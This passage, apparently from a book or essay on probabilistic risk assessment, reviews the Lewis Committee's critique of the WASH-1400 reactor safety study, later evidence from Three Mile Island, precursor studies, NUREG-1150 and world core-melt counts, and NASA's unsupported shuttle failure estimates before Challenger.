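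The team extended its results from two reactors to 100 and adjusted for local weather and population, but it did not widen the error band to account for differences between plants. These differences could be large. For example, the boiling-water reactor the team studied had an automatic device that stopped the recirculation pumps when the control rods failed to go in. The device cut the calculated probability of a melt in such an accident by a factor of 10, but many reactors lacked it in 1975 and some still did in 1978.

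The Committee also objected to the team's "smoothing" of probabilities between neighbouring release categories, which it called "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong". Smoothing happened to raise the estimated risk slightly, and the Committee remarked that there would have been an outcry if smoothing had lowered the estimate.

The error bands on the estimates of deaths were also too narrow. Experts the Committee spoke to put the dose that would kill half of a well-treated population anywhere from about 400 to 600 rads, while the study used 510. That range was enough to double or halve the estimated number of early deaths. For delayed cancers, the Committee thought an upper limit about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among specialists.

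It attributed the narrowness of these bands to the choice of experts. The study's health advisers did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, so their estimates varied less than opinion in the field did. A band based only on disagreement within a panel can be too narrow even if every member reports their beliefs honestly.

### Common causes and missing accidents

Independent safeguards provide protection and give engineers time to learn. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, then in 10,000 trials each failure would happen about 100 times, but the chance of even one full accident would be about 1%. A common-cause failure, such as a fire, can defeat all three safeguards at once without earlier warning.

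The Committee objected that Rasmussen's team had looked for common causes mainly within event trees it had already selected for other reasons, usually because they had an appreciable chance of ending in a melt. The team had discarded other accidents as too improbable, and if a fire or an earthquake made one of them likely, the search would have missed it.

For example, the team had concluded that an earthquake could melt the core only if at least two safety systems failed. The Lewis Committee found that the team had not accounted for the number of different pairs that could fail, and had used the square-root method to estimate the chance of both systems in a pair failing together. In 1976, Hsieh and Okrent had used different assumptions and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The Committee left the question open and asked for a better analysis.

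It also recommended a more practical defence against common-cause failures. Most of the events that can start them are known, including fires, floods, storms, explosions, human error and large electrical failures. If engineers protect a plant against each of these and bound the remaining risk, it matters much less whether an event tree includes every link between safety systems.

Since the study came out, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple its risk estimate, but not every member was convinced that the list of sequences was complete. In two footnotes, von Hippel questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. He thought a system as complex as a nuclear plant might have too many accident sequences, known and unknown, to justify such confidence about their total probability.

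His argument is hard to refute from the study itself. Rasmussen's figure was around 200 times lower than the 1% a year that the operating record could support by 1978, and all of that difference came from the analysis. If the team had left something out, the record was too short to reveal it.

### The Browns Ferry fire

A fire revealed one omission while the team was finishing its work. On 22 March 1975, human error started the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had boiling-water reactors. The electrical cables for backup systems were supposed to be far enough apart that one fire could not disable them all, but some were too close together, and the fire knocked out several systems that should have been independent. The Committee called the fire the most serious accident there had been at a commercial light-water reactor in the United States.

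The reactor's fuel was still hot and boiling away its cooling water, and operators needed the relief valves to keep the pressure low. Seven of the 11 valves failed early in the fire. After five and a half hours the other four failed, and the only pump still adding water was a control-rod system pump that was too small to do the job for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

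The 1974 draft discussed large electrical fires but did not quantify their risk. For the final report, Rasmussen's team estimated that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry had a one in 300 chance of melting the core, and concluded that adding it made no significant difference to the study's results.

The estimated risk from fires depended heavily on that one-in-300 chance of a melt. Commercial reactors had had one such fire in roughly 200 reactor-years of operation, which implies about one melt from fire in 60,000 reactor-years (1/200 × 1/300), a third of the study's total for all accidents. If the chance of a melt had been one in 100, fires alone would have caused about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. That equals the study's whole estimate, so adding fires would have doubled the risk, which is the Committee's threshold for a significant omission.

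The Committee rejected how the team had calculated its number. The last four valves failed at a fairly late stage, when the fuel was boiling water away more slowly than at the start, so it mattered how likely they had been to fail earlier. The team assumed that the valves had the same chance of failing in each hour, and took the one observed time, five and a half hours, as the average. Under this exponential model, the chance of failing before the average time is always 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

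However, the valves had not failed at random. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the operators had been using the valves so often. The time of failure depended on how much air was in the tank and how quickly the operators used it, and the team's formula included neither.

The Committee compared this to predicting a car's mileage. Suppose a car has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. If we take 250 miles as the average and assume that the car is equally likely to stop in any given mile, it has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on its next tank. Nobody would believe that, because we know that cars stop when they run out of petrol. The same formula makes even less sense for repairs, because it gives some chance that a repair will take almost no time, when every repair takes some minimum time.

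People had argued for years about whether the Browns Ferry fire was a "near miss". The Committee thought the answer depended on which parts of the accident could have gone differently by chance. A meteorite that lands within 100 yards of you is a near miss because where it lands is random. Hundreds of cars may pass within five feet of yours on a two-way street every day, but these are not near misses because the drivers are steering. The Committee found few random elements in the fire, so it declined to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low.

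The Committee also did not treat the fire as proof that the study was wrong. When many rare accidents are possible, one of them may well happen even if each is very unlikely. It thought people should use the fire to learn about what was hardest to quantify, such as human behaviour, common-cause failures and the quality of construction. A person had started the fire and builders had broken the rules on cables, but people had also saved the reactor by improvising with whatever still worked.

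### Why a wider band raises the risk

Widening the band of a log-normal distribution leaves the median where it is but raises the mean, and a short formula gives the size of the increase. If the band is a factor of k each way and has a 90% chance of containing the true value, then:

σ = ln(k) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ measures the spread of the curve. For the study's median of 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years and a factor of 5, σ is 0.98 and the mean is about 8 per 100,000. The Committee did not propose a wider band, so the other two rows in the table below are only illustrations.

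| Error band | Range for the core-melt rate, per reactor-year | Mean rate | Melts expected from 100 reactors in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 13 in 100,000 | 0.4 |
| Factor of 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | 42 in 100,000 | 1.3 |

All three rows have the same median, one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. With a factor of 5, a country with 100 reactors would probably get through 30 years without a melt, and with a factor of 30 it should expect about one. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing accidents needs the mean, because the expected harm depends on it, and an error band that is too narrow makes both the mean and the estimated risk too low.

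This calculation is weak because most of the increase comes from the far upper end of the curve, where there are no data. For the control rods, if there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, the mean of the log-normal curve is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the top of the range. Nobody who had thought about control rods would believe that. Very wide bands make the mean depend on the shape of the curve, so an analyst who reports a mean should also show how much it changes with a different shape.

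### What the Committee wanted to keep

Despite its criticisms, the Committee called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort and the best single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. It judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. The study had found a pair of weak valves at Surry, which had already led the industry to deal with the problem in the reactors that had it.

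The Committee mainly advised using the method to rank accident sequences, so that regulators could focus on the ones that mattered. The NRC's research and regulation did not yet reflect what the study had found about small leaks, transients and human error. Where data were poor, analysts could still use the trees to work out how an accident might develop. They should then state the limits of their knowledge, give bounds if they could, and not be pressed to put numbers on "that which is unquantifiable". The Committee advised against calculating absolute probabilities for a safety system unless there were enough data and the analyst could quantify the uncertainty.

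At the staff briefing in December 1978, people disagreed about whether the numbers could safely be used even to rank accidents. Commissioner John Ahearne had understood Lewis to mean that the uncertainties were too large for any use of the numbers, absolute or relative. Rankings may be more reliable than absolute estimates because an error can affect two estimates equally. If the study's failure rate for pumps is three times too low, and two accident sequences each depend on one pump failing, both estimates are three times too low and their order stays the same. But an accident missing from the list has no rank, as was nearly the case with fire.

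The Committee also wanted other experts to be able to check the work, but it found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that reviewers could not trace a calculation from beginning to end. It suggested that an index might have helped. The team had also not always responded well to criticism. Reviewers repeatedly asked it to label the deaths in the Executive Summary's graphs as "early" deaths, because the graphs left out later deaths from cancer, but it never did.

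### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had already published its own reviews of WASH-1400 when it hired the consulting firm Science Applications to compare them with the Lewis Committee's. The reviews agreed on most issues, but the firm rejected the Committee's view that nobody could tell whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. It concluded that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. It also concluded that the error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13.

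Even the industry's own research body did not defend the factor of five. The band extends a factor of about 18 each way if the 13 multiplies its whole width, or 65 if it multiplies each side separately.

Its claim about the mean is harder to accept. Dividing 8 in 100,000 by 12 gives about one melt in 150,000 reactor-years. Because the bands are so wide, the median would be much lower, between one in 700,000 and one in 4 million if the distribution is log-normal. Estimates that low depend even more than Rasmussen's did on the analysts having found every important accident, which von Hippel doubted. The industry also had an interest in a low figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

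### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

When WASH-1400 came out in 1975, the NRC called it "a soundly based and impressive work" in a press release and repeated the Executive Summary's figure of one in five billion for people living near a reactor. In a policy statement dated 18 January 1979, which the NRC's chairman sent to three congressional committees (Hendrie 1979), the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It accepted the Committee's findings, including its verdict on the error bands, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

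The Commission also gave its staff detailed instructions:

- They could send out copies of WASH-1400 only together with the Lewis Committee's report and the new statement.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but could use them to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account.
- Anyone comparing nuclear risks with other risks had to mention the wide range of uncertainty, and how hard it was to have much confidence in estimates far below what experience could confirm.

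Von Hippel had made that last point in his footnotes, and it was now official guidance.

In the television discussion a few days later, the guests drew very different conclusions. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said that the industry relied on engineering standards and several layers of backup systems to make its plants safe, and had never relied on the study for this. He added that no one had died in a nuclear accident at an American power plant. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the uncertainties were now so great that nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he accepted that they might be safe. He wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating reactor. Lewis did not think that his report justified this. He proposed instead that an independent body investigate minor incidents at reactors, as the National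 Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft accidents, because such incidents could reveal problems that theory alone would miss.

The Commission gave its staff until 30 June 1979 to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March, before the procedures were due.

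## Did later reactor experience confirm the estimate?

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's Executive Summary. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped, cutting off the reactor's usual cooling. Backup pumps started, but no water got through at first because workers had left valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and reduced the flow. About half the core melted, but the reactor vessel and the containment building held.

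A stuck relief valve is in effect a small leak, and small leaks had been the largest contributor to the predicted melts at Surry. A presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated the accident and noted that it was of the type WASH-1400 had found most probable for a similar reactor. A later review committee, whose report appears in Taylor's *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (1990), said the accident had in effect confirmed a WASH-1400 prediction. Rasmussen sat on that committee, but the accident did match the prediction.

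The study had not foreseen operators shutting off cooling that worked. Its fault trees covered operators' failures to take necessary actions. Analysts call harmful actions errors of commission, and these are much harder to list than failures to act because a confused operator can do many different things. Risk studies still commonly left them out in 1990.

As a single event, the accident also cannot show whether Rasmussen's median estimate was too low or the plants had been unlucky. American reactors had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the median of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. At the top of the study's error band, one in 4,000, it was about 10%.

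The Three Mile Island accident revived probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian describes as dead "for two months" after the Commission's January 1979 statement. Inquiries into the accident called for more use of PRA, and by 1982 the chairman of the Commission (NRC), Nunzio Palladino, considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspection priorities. In 1983 Robert Bernero of the NRC, quoted in Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000), said that the nuclear community had been preoccupied with using PRA to show that plants met safety goals. It had neglected using PRA to find weaknesses to fix, which is how the method had anticipated this kind of accident.

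### Estimating the rate from near-accidents

The Lewis Committee had urged the NRC to analyse precursors as they occurred, and in summer 1979 the agency began a programme to do so at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982) presented the first results. Plant owners had sent the government about 19,400 reports of failures and unusual events between 1969 and 1979. The analysts screened the abstracts, examined 529 reports in detail and kept 169 as precursors. An event qualified if a safety function had failed completely, if more than one had been impaired, or if something rare had happened, such as a total loss of grid power.

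They then used event trees to estimate how likely a core melt had been, given what had already gone wrong. If a plant had found a safety system broken when nothing else was wrong, they estimated the chance that an accident would have begun while the system was out of action.

In February 1973, for example, ice jammed the valves that supplied emergency water to two pumps at the Maine Yankee plant. The analysts assumed that a fault found in a test had existed for half the time since the previous test, so they recorded this one as lasting 360 hours. At Rasmussen's rate of one small leak in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a leak in those 360 hours was about one in 24,000. The assumption is reasonable on average, but it probably greatly overstated the exposure in this case, because the ice storm had happened earlier the same day and the valves had probably been jammed for only hours.

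The analysts classed 52 precursors as significant, meaning that each had at least a one in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. Human error played a part in about 38% of them. The analysts added up the probabilities and divided by 432 reactor-years, which gave between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly 30 to 90 times Rasmussen's median. Three Mile Island counted as a probability of 1 because its core had melted, and it supplied about half of the total.

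The precursor study also estimated failure rates for individual systems, and most were within a factor of ten of WASH-1400's. An exception was the backup feedwater system, whose valves were closed at Three Mile Island. The study estimated that it failed 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, about 30 times WASH-1400's rate. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reassessed the same events and still got a rate about six times WASH-1400's. Surry's system may have been better than most, since estimates for different plants varied by up to a factor of 100.

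### The industry's rebuttal

INPO recalculated the significant precursors and got lower probabilities for nearly all of them except Three Mile Island. The largest disagreement was over the Browns Ferry fire, where the NRC's contractors put the chance of a core melt at 39% and INPO put it below 0.4%, close to the one in 300 that Rasmussen's team had used.

Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, traced the gap to a few judgements. The contractors assumed that the fire had certainly disabled high-pressure cooling, while INPO gave that a 5% chance. The contractors gave low-pressure cooling a 10% chance of failing, and INPO gave it 1%. According to the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983), the differences came mainly from how much credit each side gave operators for repairing equipment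 in time. The operators at Browns Ferry saved the reactor, which supports giving them some credit, but one success is not enough to tell whether their chance of success was 61% or 99.6%.

INPO also objected to adding a real accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. NRC staff agreed that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 biased the estimate upwards. Joseph Minarick told the subcommittee that the figure could also be three times too high because the calculation treated related failures as independent.

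Other errors made the estimate too low. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the reports, they found four more precursors, and they estimated that they had caught 83% of the total. They had also given a low probability to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where emergency cooling had been cut back much as it later was at Three Mile Island. The analysts relied on plant reports, and the one from Davis-Besse had not adequately described the reduction in cooling.

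Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the company whose staff wrote the precursor study, so they were not wholly independent. Their simplest calculation ignored the precursors and divided one melt by 432 reactor-years, which gives 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, within the study's range. They concluded that the precursor figure was a rough indicator of the industry's past performance and that comparing it with a PRA of a particular plant had no real meaning. The figure averaged many different plants, and owners had since corrected many of the faults that produced it.

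The evidence from the next two years suggests that the corrections helped. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981 gave a rate of about 1.6 severe core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, compared with 23 per 10,000 for the earlier period. Three Mile Island accounted for half of the earlier figure, but even without it the rate fell about sevenfold. The new figure was still three times Rasmussen's median. Sattison warns against inferring a long-term trend from the programme's later reports, because the NRC kept changing how it selected and modelled events.

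### A second look at Surry and Peach Bottom

The NRC also repeated Rasmussen's exercise. Its *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. After three formal peer reviews found defects in the methods of a 1987 draft, the analysts redid the work with better data for the final report.

The analysts used formal expert elicitation for questions that neither records nor calculations could settle. Panels of specialists studied and discussed the evidence, and each member then gave a probability distribution in a separate interview. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weight, so disagreement among the experts widened the final distribution. Rasmussen's choice of health advisers, by contrast, had kept much of the disagreement in the field out of his results.

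The review committee compared the two studies for the plants they had in common, leaving out accidents that begin outside the plant, such as those caused by earthquakes. Its chair, Herbert Kouts, had also served on the Lewis Committee.

| | WASH-1400 (1975) | NUREG-1150 (1989 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Surry, median core-melt or core-damage rate | 1 in 17,000 reactor-years | 1 in 43,000 |
| Peach Bottom, median rate | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 530,000 |
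| Surry, upper limit (95th percentile) divided by median | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Peach Bottom, upper limit divided by median | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Surry, share of core-damage accidents in which the containment stays intact | None | 82% |
| Peach Bottom, share in which the containment stays intact | None | 26% |

The lower rates do not show that Rasmussen's were too high, because both plants had changed. Peach Bottom's owner had added a way to vent the containment and better protection against control rod failure. Surry's owner had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors so each could help the other. The improvements at Surry outweighed a newly recognised danger, failure of the seals on the main coolant pumps, which raised the estimated likelihood of a small leak tenfold. Rasmussen's team had missed this danger, which cannot be seen from the totals alone.

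The uncertainty ranges for core damage were about as wide as WASH-1400's, which the Lewis Committee had called too narrow. The distributions for the harm from an accident were much wider, and some were so skewed that the mean lay above the 95th percentile.

Kouts's committee thought the study represented the state of the art, but advised caution with very low estimates. The analysts had left out sabotage, errors of commission and accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, and they had no way to include the quality of a plant's management. As an example of how careful analysis can miss hidden links, the committee cited the Swedish plant Ringhals 1, where a PRA found that safety equipment and ordinary equipment shared some electrical protection circuits. The committee had more confidence in a low estimate for a large release when it combined a moderate melt rate with a reliable containment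 than when it depended mainly on a very low melt rate, because a strong containment works against many kinds of accident.

### Counting the melts

By the mid-2020s, power reactors around the world had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's median rate, they should have had about one core melt. The usual count is five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. If Rasmussen's rate were right and the melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

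Five melts in 20,000 reactor-years is one per 4,000 reactor-years, the upper end of the error band Rasmussen's team published. But the answer depends on what one counts. The intervals in this table are 95% ranges that treat each counted accident as independent, and the reactor-years are rounded.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted power reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
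| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Light-water reactors only, every melted reactor | 4 | 16,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 1,600 |
| Light-water reactors only, Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 66,000 to 1 in 2,200 |
| United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

The three melts at Fukushima had a common cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators and electrical equipment. Treating the melts as independent events overstates the evidence, so the interval in the first row is too narrow. Counting Fukushima once brings the estimate of one in 20,000 back inside the interval. Counting it once is right for estimating how often accidents with at least one melt occur, but an estimate of total harm still has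 to include all three damaged reactors.

Chernobyl is a poor test of WASH-1400. Its reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and had no containment building like Surry's. A surge of power destroyed it during a test, whereas Rasmussen's team had studied fuel that overheats because cooling fails.

The count also depends on whether it includes older, smaller accidents. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these four would raise the total to nine and the rate to about one in 2,200. But none of them happened in a light-water reactor, and in most of them only a small part of the fuel melted.

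Since 1979, American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a melt. At the earlier rate of one in 432 reactor-years, about ten would have melted. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate since 1979 is about one in 1,500 per reactor-year, still more than ten times Rasmussen's median. The 1970s rate therefore did not persist, but the American record cannot confirm his estimate of one in 20,000.

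Defenders of the study can reply that a world average does not test an estimate made for American plants. The risk at a coastal plant depends on the height of its sea wall and the history of its coast, and a world average contains no information about either.

That reply works better for Chernobyl than for Fukushima. The reactors that melted in Japan were boiling-water reactors with the same general type of containment as Peach Bottom, and they melted after losing all electrical power. NUREG-1150 had identified that accident as the largest contributor to core damage at Peach Bottom. The engineers were largely right about how a loss of power leads to melted fuel. But the totals for both American plants in the comparison above left out natural events that could cut off power, even at several reactors at once.

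The evidence suggests that the estimate of one in 20,000 was probably too low for the reactors of the 1970s, and perhaps several times too low for the world's reactors as a group. It does not suggest that the estimate was off by a factor of a thousand. The true rate for Surry and Peach Bottom in 1975 remains unknown because neither plant has had a core melt and both have changed since then.

### How regulators use the numbers

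In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The results varied more than the differences between the plants would explain. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that the chance of an accident at Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be about 13 times that at Sequoyah, a plant of the same design with the same owner. After recalculation, the difference was a factor of two.

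The NRC also uses PRA to decide when to send a special inspection team and how seriously to treat a violation, which it grades from green through white and yellow to red. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compared plant owners' risk estimates with the NRC's for ten yellow and red findings since 2000. The owners' estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's, almost the same gap as the report found for the ten most serious precursors of the 1970s. The sample probably exaggerates the typical gap because it includes only serious findings, for which the NRC's estimate had to be high. Even so, the two sides still reached very different estimates for the same events despite having better data.

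Regulators have therefore not relied on the estimate alone. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner who wants to use a risk estimate to justify changing a plant's licence must show that the change adds little risk. The guide treats an increase of less than one core-damage accident in a million reactor-years as very small. It allows increases up to ten times larger only if the plant's total rate is below about one in 10,000 reactor-years. However low the estimate, the owner must also meet the existing regulations or obtain an exemption, keep adequate safety margins and independent layers of protection, and monitor what happens after the change.

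Engineers can sometimes change a plant so that an uncertain number matters less. Kouts's committee described how several countries had fitted filtered vents to their reactors' containments. Nobody could say precisely how likely a containment was to burst under pressure in a severe accident. A vent releases the pressure through a filter before the containment bursts, but it slightly raises the chance of a small, unnecessary release of radioactivity.

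## Where did NASA's figure of one loss in 100,000 flights come from?

While the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was returning to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) after Three Mile Island, NASA had no comparable study of the space shuttle. It still needed failure probabilities, because it planned to launch two probes that carried plutonium, Galileo to Jupiter and Ulysses to study the sun. Their generators turned the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, and an accident during launch could have scattered the plutonium into the air. According to the NRC, whose staff observed the safety review, shuttles were due to carry the probes in May and June 1986.

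A presidential directive required the president or the head of the White House science office to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department, had to estimate the risk for them. NASA supplied the data on possible launch accidents, and the Energy Department worked out how those accidents would affect the nuclear generators on board, according to *Space Solar Power Review* (1989). Trudy Bell and Karl Esch traced the history of the estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). They found that there were several studies because NASA kept changing the rocket stage that would send the Galileo spacecraft on from Earth orbit.

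### The 1985 document

On 15 February 1985, NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston issued "Space Shuttle Data for Planetary Mission RTG Safety Analysis" (an RTG is a plutonium-fuelled generator). The physicist Richard Feynman read it as a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, quotes NASA officials' argument against applying the failure rates of uncrewed rockets to the shuttle. They wrote that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They added that the success of past crewed missions had led crewed programmes to use engineering judgement where uncrewed programmes used numerical probabilities.

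Feynman asked whether "necessarily" meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that NASA rejected the history of rocket failures but relied on its own history of success. By February 1985 NASA had launched people only 46 times, without losing a crew in flight. By the rule of three, that record excludes only loss rates above about one in 15.

IEEE Spectrum describes what seems to be the same document, although the Johnson center produced a series of these analyses between 1984 and 1988, according to the UHCL Archives (2022) at the University of Houston-Clear Lake. The center's analysts used worksheets to give each possible shuttle failure a probability level. They gave level 2 to a fracture in the casing of a solid rocket booster or in the joints between its segments, which is close to what destroyed Challenger a year later. A separate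 table defined level 2 as one chance in 100,000 and called it "remote", meaning so unlikely that people could assume it would not happen.

The figure was therefore the number assigned to a category on a scale. An analyst who judged a fracture to be "remote" had put its probability at one in 100,000 without counting or multiplying anything. The figure also covered only one kind of failure. A 1983 study for the Air Force listed 14 kinds that could destroy a shuttle, and if each had a probability of one in 100,000, the risk per flight would be about one in 7,000.

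The analysts explained that they had no better numbers because NASA had decided early in the programme not to use probabilities in designing the shuttle. It thought the testing needed to verify them was impractical, and it was right, since confirming one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. But Rasmussen's team had faced the same shortage of experience and had worked from the failure rates of parts instead. NASA's analysts wrote that standard failure-rate data were "pessimistic" for crewed spacecraft, whose contractors had to meet stricter quality rules.

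### The discouraging Apollo estimate

NASA had helped develop the techniques that Rasmussen's team used, and it later wrote in its guide to PRA that it would have been a natural leader in the field. The usual explanation for why it didn't lead is that a study had once estimated that the moon landings had a very low chance of success.

That story comes from an IEEE Spectrum interview with Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during the Apollo programme. He recalled that General Electric did a full numerical risk assessment of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely, and put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if made public, and stopped the work. Cohen said NASA "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment afterwards.

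The 5% figure relies on Cohen's memory about 20 years later, and the article does not cite the study. There is better evidence that NASA discarded a pessimistic Apollo estimate. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told a House hearing in March 1986 that the results of one such study had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety during Apollo, also told IEEE Spectrum that NASA "threw all that garbage out".

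If Cohen remembered the number correctly, the estimate was very wrong. NASA attempted seven moon landings, six succeeded, and every crew came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would be about one in ten million. Engineers may have improved the spacecraft after the study, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes the Apollo analysts' pessimistic estimates to the deliberately high failure rates they used for each subsystem to deal with uncertainty. These overestimates compound across subsystems. If a mission needs 30 systems to work and each actually fails once in 100 missions, the mission succeeds about 74% of the time. If the analyst cautiously enters one failure in ten for each system, the calculated chance of success falls to about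 4%.

The wrong answer discredited the method, so NASA abandoned it instead of correcting the inputs. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that within a few years, people at the agency were casually quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million, for both subsystems and whole missions, with little justification.

### Critical items and waivers

Instead of PRA, NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis. The contractor that built each part of the shuttle listed the ways its hardware could fail and the worst result of each failure. A failure that could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle was Criticality 1, one that could end the mission was Criticality 2, and any other was Criticality 3. An "R" marked hardware with a backup.

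NASA kept a critical items list of parts that could cause serious harm and did not meet its design and reliability requirements. To fly with one of these parts, managers had to approve a waiver that gave a written reason for keeping it. The list grew from 2,369 items before the Challenger accident to 4,686 after NASA reviewed its analyses in response.

This method would have worked quite well on the imaginary plant with two pumps and one power supply. Engineers would have rated the supply Criticality 1, because its failure alone melts the core, and the pumps 1R. But they could not have learned from the ratings that the supply caused ten of every eleven melts, or whether it deserved more attention than the thousands of other entries on the list. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that a Criticality 1 part that almost never fails can be less dangerous than several parts that have backups but fail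 often, especially if those parts tend to fail together.

NASA also analysed hazards from the crew, the environment and the connections between parts of the shuttle. It searched once, in 1978, for failures that could cascade from one system to another. A National Research Council committee, whose 1988 review IEEE Spectrum summarises, found that NASA had not addressed the relative likelihood of the hazards in any of this work. One NASA flow chart showed hazard analysis as a box with no arrow leading to the decisions on waivers.

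The boosters are an example of how waivers worked. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments. After seal damage on a flight in April 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on later flights, so they could not go ahead unless someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) quotes the commission's finding that six waivers in a row followed before Challenger's last flight.

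In a talk about the investigation, Feynman (1987) described a page of recommendations from a NASA briefing on the seals. NASA first listed the lack of a good second seal in the joint as "most critical" and recommended fixing it as soon as possible. Further down the page, it stated that it was safe to continue flying. Even a rough estimate of how often the joint would fail would have made it harder to accept both statements.

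NASA also collected little of the data needed for an estimate. It kept no record of how long shuttle components had been in use. George Rodney, who led safety at NASA after the accident, told IEEE Spectrum that such records were easy to get but expensive, and "a big bookkeeping problem". His deputy said the normal practice was to certify a component and stop taking data, so after 28 flights NASA had less than 28 flights' worth of data.

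### Estimates from other rockets

Outside analysts had data from decades of solid-fuel rocket launches in the United States. The first contractor to study the Galileo launch, the J. H. Wiggins Company of California, published three volumes between 1979 and 1982. It found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The Space Shuttle Range Safety Ad Hoc Committee, which oversaw the contract, decided that this rate was too high for the shuttle because some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. It chose to "assume" a probability of one in 1,000 for each booster. It then added a second value of one in 10,000, reasoning that engineers had improved the design and manufacture of these motors to make them safe for crews.

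Better engineering is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but the committee gave no evidence for the size of the reduction. Its first value was 17 to 29 times lower than the record, and its second was ten times lower than its first. Wiggins put the overall risk of losing a shuttle during launch between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. But if each of the two boosters had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, as the committee estimated, a booster would fail on about one flight in 500, which is above Wiggins's range.

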